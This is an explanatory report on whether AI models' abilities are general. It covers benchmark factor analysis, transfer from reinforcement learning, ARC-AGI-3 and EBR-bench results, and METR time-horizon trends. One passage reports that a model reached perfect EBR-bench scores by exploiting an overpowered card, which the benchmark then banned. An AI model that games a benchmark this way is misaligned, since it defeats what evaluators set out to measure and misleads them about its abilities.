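A researcher who gave many such tests and ran a factor analysis would find a strong general factor, corresponding to the total quality of all 100 modules. Each test would correlate with that total at about 0.71, so the total would account for about half the variation in each test (0.71² ≈ 0.5), as Spearman's g would. Yet this factor is only a sum over modules, none of which does anything general. If each task uses a fraction f of the modules, two tasks correlate at about f, so Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 would require each task to use about 73 of the 100.

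Thomson's argument only partly weakens the third premise. If training on one task raises the quality of all 50 of its modules by one unit, the score on that task rises by 50. The score on a typical second task rises by 25, because it uses half of the improved modules. Gains can therefore spread between tasks even without a general ability. Under Thomson's argument, a single source of intelligence can't be inferred from the correlations, but broad improvement requires only enough overlap between tasks.

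Abilities could also become correlated as they develop, if each makes the others easier to acquire. A child who reads well learns more history, and knowing some history makes the next book easier to read. Psychologists call this mutualism. It would produce a general factor even if there were no general ability, and it would let gains in one ability spread to others.

### More of everything

AI models' scores on different tasks can correlate even if the tasks share no modules. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. The size of a training run can play the same role as age. A larger run usually produces a model with more weights, trained on more text about every subject, so the model improves at both translation and arithmetic even if the two have nothing in common inside the network.

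This effect could account for very high correlations. Suppose that scores on two unrelated tasks each depend on the size of the training run, which contributes a variance of 4, and on separate influences, which contribute a variance of 1. The scores would correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, which is higher than the average correlation Ilić and Gignac found. They also found that models with more weights had higher general scores (a correlation of 0.54), although the gains were steepest below about 10 billion weights.

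Developers also cause scores to correlate, because they know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at and can collect training data for all of them. Epoch AI's analysis describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

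The difference matters greatly for forecasts. In the contingent world, Epoch AI writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Models could still get better at almost everything as long as developers had the money, data and computing power to keep improving them, but nobody could expect that progress to carry over to tasks developers had neglected.

### Removing the effects of date and size

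If the general factor came entirely from steady progress, it should disappear when researchers compare each model with the norm at the time of its release. Krakauer tested this with 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU, two mathematics tests, a programming test and GPQA Diamond. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. The first component still explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively. Steady progress over time therefore explains only part of the pattern. However, this method doesn't remove differences in model size, and a company may release a large model and a small one in the same month.

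Kearns examined the effect of model size using 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. Scores on the sets correlated at 0.64 on average. After Kearns subtracted the score that each model's number of weights would predict, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains part of the correlation but much of it remains. Differences in the amount of training text could explain some of the remainder, since these can be large even between models of the same size.

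Kearns also built a "structured capabilities model". Unlike ordinary factor analysis, it allows an AI model's size to influence each of its abilities, and it connects abilities to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation in the ordinary analysis, while the three largest factors in the new one accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. These three corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and the detection of things like sarcasm, and to keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for size.

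Another of Kearns's results makes that conclusion doubtful. A version of the analysis with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so a general factor might still lie above them, as it does above the narrower abilities in many theories of human intelligence. The new model predicted scores on question sets it had not seen better than a method based on principal components for 12 of the 19 sets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

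Among open models, scores on different tests also correlate because thousands of these models are modified versions of the same few base models. If a base model is good at both law and algebra, its descendants will inherit both strengths. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) accounts for shared base models in its analysis of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. It finds that general problem-solving contributes to following instructions, which contributes to mathematical reasoning. If this is right, improving general problem-solving would help with the other two abilities, but improving mathematical reasoning would not necessarily help with anything else. However, this order is inferred from statistical analysis of existing models, and it depends on assumptions that only an experiment could check.

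### Where the rankings disagree

Models can have different strengths even when there is a strong general factor. After Epoch AI removed the main component of its benchmark data, models scored high on the next one if they were good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest scores on this component, and OpenAI's models had the five lowest. The component was only borderline significant statistically, but it matched Anthropic's well-known focus on programming. Epoch AI took it as slight evidence for the contingent world, because the extra work on programming had not made Claude exceptional at mathematics.

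Later data partly support this. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that, in most generations, Claude models had done better at software engineering than their general scores would predict. Their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both came within one point of their general scores on an index based only on mathematics. This could be because Anthropic put more work into mathematics, or because its work on programming began to improve the models' mathematics too.

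In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles and on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles were not necessarily the ones people preferred, nor did they reliably do better on tests of answering questions, extracting names from text and programming. The authors conclude that evaluators should measure how widely and reliably a model performs and stop assuming that a hidden quantity called intelligence lies behind the results.

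This divergence is a problem for anyone who treats one puzzle score as a measure of everything, but it is weaker evidence about the general factor. Dhar and colleagues show it in charts and do not calculate a correlation. People who vote on answers also reward tone and layout, which have little to do with mental ability. Rankings also often disagree when the models are close together. If two tests correlate at 0.8 across all models, the correlation falls to about 0.32 among models whose scores on the first test are a quarter as spread out, even though the tests are the same. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 units of one another, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were more than a full unit apart.

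The same effect could account for some of the decline that Krakauer's title refers to. The first component explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released over the next six months. Krakauer thinks laboratories had begun to specialise, which is plausible, but the later models also had higher scores and less room to differ on the easier tests. For the period after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, he had only four models with complete results on four of the benchmarks, which was too few to test whether a second factor had appeared.

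Krakauer also argues that beneath the general factor, gains in one ability come at the expense of others. When he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average was −0.24. But the subtraction would produce almost exactly this result whether or not any real trade-off exists. The five benchmarks contribute nearly equally to the component, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be close to −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

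### Telling a common ability from a shared cause

Finding more such correlations won't show which explanation is correct, because several explanations predict them. But these explanations make different predictions about what would happen if a developer trained a finished model further on only one task.

| Why scores on A and B correlate | What happens to B |
|---|---|
| Both depend on one common ability | It improves, if the training raises that ability |
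| They use some of the same modules | It improves in proportion to the overlap |
| Larger training runs supply more of what each needs | Nothing |
| Developers train for both | Nothing |

Training experiments of this sort are the most direct test, because the researcher can change one thing and compare the result with an untouched copy of the same model, which psychologists can't do with people. Even so, a failure to improve at B would not rule out a common ability, since training on A might teach a trick that works only for A. The evidence for a common ability would be more convincing if many different kinds of training all raised the same set of untrained abilities.

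Researchers could also compare existing models that have the same size, data, training compute and release date, and check whether those that do better at law still do better at chemistry. If the correlation vanished, differences in those factors would probably explain why the scores correlate across models in general. Few developers publish enough about their leading models to make this comparison possible.

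A third approach is to test whether a detailed profile predicts performance better than a single score. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes a method called ADeLe, which rates each task on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention and reasoning it demands and how unusual it is. It then profiles each model on the same dimensions to predict how it will do on new tasks. If one common ability accounted for most of the differences in performance, the full profile should predict only slightly better than a single score. A large improvement would mean that the single score hides differences that matter, though it would not show where those differences came from.

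Epoch AI suggests finding a test that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. They should in the deep world but not in the contingent world. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. The tests that attract attention are also often the ones on which the best models do badly, which would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

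## Transfer to untrained tasks and ordinary work

In many experiments, researchers have trained a finished model further on one subject and tested it on others. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models usually improve on some untrained subjects too, but which ones varies from model to model, and other skills often get worse.

### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

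*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, on the same mathematics problems. One was reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correct final answers. The other was imitation of worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, reinforcement learning raised the score from 13% to 56%, and imitation of long solutions raised it to 52%.

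The two training methods had different effects outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the score on a programming test from 30% to 41% and left the ability to follow instructions intact, at 70%. Imitation lowered the programming score to 22% and the instruction-following score to 42%, although it helped with graduate-level science almost as much as reinforcement learning did. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared more than 20 models that other developers had trained.

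Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment on the same Qwen model and on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, using mathematics problems from Huan's collection. Each model made about 1.6 million attempts at the problems during reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the scores before and after this training, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
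| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

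On the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Although both models were trained on the same problems, Qwen became worse at using software tools and Gemma became better.

Some of these changes probably have little to do with ability. Before any extra training, the Qwen model scored 54% on the planning test in Cheng's experiment but only 11% in Huan's. Most of the 55-point planning gain that Huan and colleagues found must therefore depend on how they tested the original model. A model fresh from pre-training can often answer a question but fails to give the answer in the form the test requires, and practice with automatically marked mathematics teaches it to finish with a clear answer. That would also explain the jump on conversational questions. Test conditions can also make losses misleading. Cheng's imitation-trained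 models scored zero on a science test that allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, perhaps because they had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked at subjects further from mathematics, including law, finance and medicine. They compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of task the models had practised and fell by 3.2 points on other kinds. Twelve of the 18 models got worse on the other kinds, but the changes ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

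Because those models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Practice at mathematics helped with programming, but practice at either one didn't help with knowledge-heavy subjects. The copy that practised on knowledge-heavy questions got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge-heavy questions. A model that small can store a limited number of facts, and practice at reasoning can't supply a rule of law or a drug's side effects that it never learned. Larger models know more, so this may limit them less.

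In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics improved performance on both easier and harder mathematics, barely changed programming and science scores, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), by contrast, training on algorithmic tasks raised scores by 29% in algebra and 22% in geometry. Training on games raised algebra scores by 22%, even though the models did poorly at the games.

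### How one change can help and harm

It is odd that a model could improve at algebra by playing games badly. Cheng and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their simplified account, a model answers a question in two stages, first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Its chance of success is

R = Σ π(z) × r(z), summed over the available strategies z,

where π(z) is the probability that the model chooses strategy z, and r(z) is the probability that the strategy then produces a correct answer. Training on mathematics changes the model's preferences among strategies, and the new preferences carry over to other questions that the model represents in a similar way.

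Suppose a model tries exhaustive search on 70% of programming problems and looks for a shortcut on the other 30%. If exhaustive search works in 20% of cases and shortcuts work in 60%, the model solves 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 32% of the problems. If training on mathematics reverses these proportions, it solves 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 48%, without getting better at either method. On problems where exhaustive search works in 60% of cases and shortcuts in 20%, the same change lowers the score from 48% to 32%.

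Cheng and colleagues found signs of such a shift. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before and after training, and grouped the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies could be new, or the original model could use them too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

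If training only changes preferences, the original model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. On the 2024 AIME, training doubled the success rate with one attempt, from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 90% of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved 83%. But the contest has only 30 problems, so the difference is two problems. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original model almost always failed, the trained model did better with both one attempt and 1,024. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 51%, compared with 34% for the original model.

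*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) further supports the idea that much of the gain comes from general working habits. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) suggests a limit to this. In mathematics, programming and science, which pre-training covers well, reinforcement learning can draw out knowledge the model gained in pre-training. In areas that pre-training covers poorly, the model is more likely to have to learn new reasoning skills.

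This matters for the third premise, that improvement is broad. Changing which strategies a model tends to use can raise scores in many subjects at once and takes little training, so it could produce fast, broad gains for a while. But it can't add strategies the model lacks, and the strategy that suits most tasks will be wrong for some.

### Longer jobs

The experiments so far used short questions and models far smaller than the leading ones. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, has tried longer jobs and larger models. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The reward was the fraction of hidden checks that the finished work passed, or zero if the model broke any existing feature that the checks covered.

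After training, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks the researchers tried. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 67% to 82%. On SWE-Marathon, where an agent may work for up to ten hours on a complete system, it finished five of 20 projects, up from one. Before training, most of its failures on one of the benchmarks had been near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the required tests. In the pairs of attempts the researchers read, the trained model attended more closely to the whole specification and tested its work against the requirements. These habits are useful, but all six benchmarks measure programming, so the results don't show whether the model improved at other kinds of work.

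An earlier experiment examined transfer across a wider gap between training and test tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 363 tasks with spreadsheets, calendars, file systems and other office tools. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests how well models repair real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before.

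Checking one's work is useful in both spreadsheets and programming, so the habit could plausibly transfer. But before the reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and could have learned the habit from those. The result also comes from a single training run, without a test of statistical significance, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in concluding that such data generalise.

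### Puzzles and games that resist practice

Chollet's ARC-AGI series is the best-known attempt at a benchmark that developers can't prepare for. It is meant to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The first two versions use grid puzzles. The third, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Untrained people can solve all the games.

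At first, AI models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, recorded scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By November the leading models had solved nearly everything, according to *Results*, the scoreboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
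|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 70 points apart on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 scored close to full marks on the puzzles when it could barely play the games. Scores on one ARC test have therefore been a poor guide to scores on the next, even though Chollet's group designed all the tests to measure the same thing.

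Scores also depend on the test conditions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It reached 99.9% with OpenAI's own system, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With that system, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI.

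That is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can quickly work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but weaker evidence of transfer from other subjects. Some of the games are public, and OpenAI could have built thousands of similar ones for practice, though outsiders don't know whether it did. The efficiency measure counts only actions within each game, not earlier practice. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games, unlike the world, are predictable and closed-ended.

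Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model improves at one hard task with repetition. The task is Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. An experienced player needs two to four hours to play the part that the benchmark covers. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) described models that played 30 times and took notes but did not improve. They scored far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21 objectives. They took reckless risks and rarely tried different decks of cards, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score.

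That result lasted about two months. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing the researcher's reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid many of the decisions the benchmark was meant to measure. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's page, now puts leading models' average performance above the median person's in its human trial, which had 13 participants after two dropped out.

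Most of that rise could come from models playing better from the start, so Epoch AI measures learning separately. It compares a model's results after ten playthroughs with its results after only two, counting the best of the last two playthroughs in each case. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. Since the weights stay fixed, the improvement has to come through the model's notes and summaries of earlier play. Outside auditors thought the set-up still held models back, so they may be able to learn more.

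### Proteins, a robot and a proof

The leading general-purpose models do well in many fields. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI claims the best results in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Companies tend to present their own results favourably. Fortune (2026) pointed out that, according to a note beneath OpenAI's scores, each was the highest at any level of reasoning effort. A larger difficulty in treating this breadth as evidence of transfer is that wide training could also produce it, as with correlated test scores. Three achievements from November 2026 show how hard it is to distinguish the two explanations.

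In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task that usually requires specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence that designs based on GPT-6.2's work attached to each of five target molecules. About 11% of the designs did so, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialised models supplied some sequences and helped choose the candidates, and GPT-6.2's pre-training data presumably included a great deal about protein design. Most likely, the model combined knowledge of biology with skill at programming. That generality is useful, but inventing the methods would have required much more of it.

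In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is the most suggestive of the three cases because controlling a body is very different from writing text. But developers train models to operate computers by looking at a screen, acting and checking the result, and controlling a robot involves a similar cycle. Developers may also have used robot simulations in training.

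The proof concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both combine many products of entries, but the permanent adds them all while the determinant subtracts half of them. The determinant is easy to compute even for large tables. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had suspected that the permanent is not, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, with versions that a computer can check. No model could have copied the answer from its training data, because nobody had it. The proof shows that a model can solve problems far harder than those it practised on. However, mathematics is one of the subjects in which developers train models most heavily, so the proof is much weaker evidence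 about whether the skill transfers to other subjects.

A developer could settle such questions by leaving one field out of a model's training and then testing the model on it. This would be expensive with a leading model, and the field would be hard to remove completely. Biology, for example, appears in textbooks, news reports and computer code.

### Skills added one at a time

Sceptics think language models can do so many tasks mainly because their training covers so much. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that the first language models were general because the public web covers so many subjects. Once developers had used nearly all of it, progress became piecemeal. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, researchers now find or generate relevant data, clean it and remove duplicates. To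 teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated websites where it can practise. Ng argues that people can adapt to a much wider range of tasks, even though they read and practise far less.

In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models learned to use browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this preparation is a waste of money if models will soon be able to learn on the job, as office workers do without rehearsing every program they might need, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

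Patel's argument overlooks that a developer can teach a model a skill once and give it to every copy, which isn't possible with office workers. If a million copies would each need an hour to learn a spreadsheet program, teaching them separately would take a million hours, and a developer could sensibly pay a great deal to avoid that even if the model were an excellent learner. So the market for practice environments doesn't by itself show that models generalise badly. EBR-bench tests more directly whether they can learn on the job. On that question, Patel had the stronger case in July 2026, but it was less secure by October.

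Joshua Gans's 2026 model, summarised on Econlib, is one explanation of why surprising errors could persist as average quality rises. It represents a system's knowledge as known points, with less reliable answers in the gaps between them. Scaling up adds points and shortens the average gap. But users encounter long gaps more often than the average suggests, because a long gap contains more of the questions people might ask (the inspection paradox).

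A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that nine gaps have a length of 1 and one has a length of 11, so the average length is 2. A question that falls at random on this line of length 20 lands in the long gap 55% of the time. The average length of the gap around a random question is

(9 × 1² + 11²) / 20 = 6.5,

more than three times the ordinary average. If scale halves every gap, both averages halve and the ratio between them stays the same. The user gets a better system, and benchmark averages continue to understate how often it fails. Gans's point is strongest when users can't see where the gaps are. A company that knows its model is weak at tax law can keep it away from tax law.

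### Whether enough tasks add up to generality

Neither Ng's account nor Gans's rules out rapid improvement. Ng expects piecemeal work and models' limited generalisation to keep driving fast progress. Some researchers go further and argue that generality is simply the product of training on many tasks. Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, and extend a standard result from learning theory to show why breadth in training should help. Their result limits how far a model's true performance can fall short of its measured performance. With n tasks instead of one, the limit tightens by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks make it about ten times as tight.

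The guarantee holds for new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. For a model trained on a hundred office jobs, it would cover an unfamiliar spreadsheet job but not steering a robot. The argument therefore depends on how much of what people want done resembles tasks developers have trained for. If practice at 363 office tasks really did improve software engineering in Surge AI's experiment, tasks can be similar enough for transfer even when their subjects seem unrelated. Hu's results on law and medicine suggest that this transfer has limits.

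The disagreement hardly matters for some purposes. An accountant who wants a tax return doesn't care whether a model generalised from other work or practised on 10,000 returns. But it matters for forecasts, because Ng's account is close to Epoch AI's contingent world, where developers pay for each gain separately. If broad training were producing a more general ability, each new skill should take fewer examples to learn than the last. Developers could test this by comparing how much data successive generations of models need to reach a fixed standard in fields they have never practised. Rising benchmark scores aren't enough to show it, because spending on data has also been rising.

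### From benchmarks to ordinary work

Ordinary jobs differ from benchmark tasks even when the subject is the same. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, measures their time horizons on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. Most real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with existing files and knowledge that nobody has written down. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A program can also pass every test and still be unacceptable to colleagues, and in later work METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the results as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

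The first of these comparisons dates from March 2025, so today's agents may handle messy tasks better. But their difficulty with such tasks follows from how developers train them. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the results, so agents get the most practice on tidy tasks, and their performance on messy ones depends on transfer. In the experiments in *Where and What to Reward?*, training on open-ended prompts improved both open-ended answers and mathematics, which is somewhat encouraging, but the experiments did not include long jobs.

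ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argued that the benchmark's games make the same demands as real-world tasks: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Results on tax work suggest that real-world tasks demand more than this. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark consists of 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, in which an agent has to read a client's records and notice issues that the client may have missed. The best model on it, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of its attempts, though it scores 72% on ARC-AGI-3. Surge AI sells data for training models on this kind of work, so it benefits if the benchmark looks hard. Passing also requires meeting 95% of the scoring criteria, so many of the failures may be mostly correct.

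Whether mostly correct work is useful depends on what checking costs. Suppose a tax return takes an accountant ten hours, checking an AI's version takes two, and a version that fails the check is worthless. If a fraction p of the AI's returns pass, the accountant spends an average of

2 + 10 × (1 − p)

hours on each. With p = 0.108 that is 10.9 hours, which is worse than doing without the AI. The AI starts to save time when p exceeds 0.2, and at p = 0.5 it saves three hours per return. If the accountant can repair a faulty version in an hour or two, even a low pass rate saves time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn a useless system into a valuable one, and a large gain on a benchmark can leave a job unchanged if checking takes as long as the work.

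In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average the scientists estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week. That estimate does not show whether they made more discoveries. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. A laboratory that already has more ideas than it can test gains little from a model that supplies them faster, unless the model also helps to pick the ones worth testing.

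## How fast measured capability has grown

Most benchmarks can't show a long trend, because within a year or two the leading models get nearly everything right. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have lasted longer. Both have risen quickly since 2023 and seem to have sped up in 2024. It is harder to say how fast intelligence itself has grown, because the answer depends on the units.

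### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. Its researchers then estimate an AI agent's time horizon in four steps:

1. They pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.)
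2. They give the agent the same instructions and run it six times on every task. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. They fit a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

The curve has the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

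- p is the agent's chance of success.
- t is the length of the task in minutes.
- α reflects how well the agent does on one-minute tasks.
- β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 4.8 and β = 0.6, that is 2^8 = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. When p is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, and the same agent's horizon is a little over 50 minutes.

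A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents finish a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it looked at repeated attempts at tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

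METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as separate one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault.

### A shrinking doubling time

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a set of 228 tasks, up from 170. The table compares estimates from the two sets. METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old estimates in both columns.

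| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth looks faster over more recent periods with either set of tasks. The new set also steepened the trend, lowering the estimate for the original GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raising GPT-5's from 2.3 hours to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The rate since 2024 is the least certain of the three because it comes from the fewest models and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

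Later METR estimates include one for Claude Opus 4.6, given in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and one for Claude Mythos Preview, given in The Decoder. METR's newest results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

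| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
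| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Not given |

Faisal puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. The table gives a rough check. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown almost 700-fold in the 42 months since GPT-4, which is about nine and a half doublings, or one every 4.4 months. That is close to METR's January estimate of 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

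### Running out of long tasks

The intervals in the table widen because METR had few tasks that could challenge the newest models. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people successfully on only five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. Only five of the 228 tasks would take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours measured with this set are unreliable.

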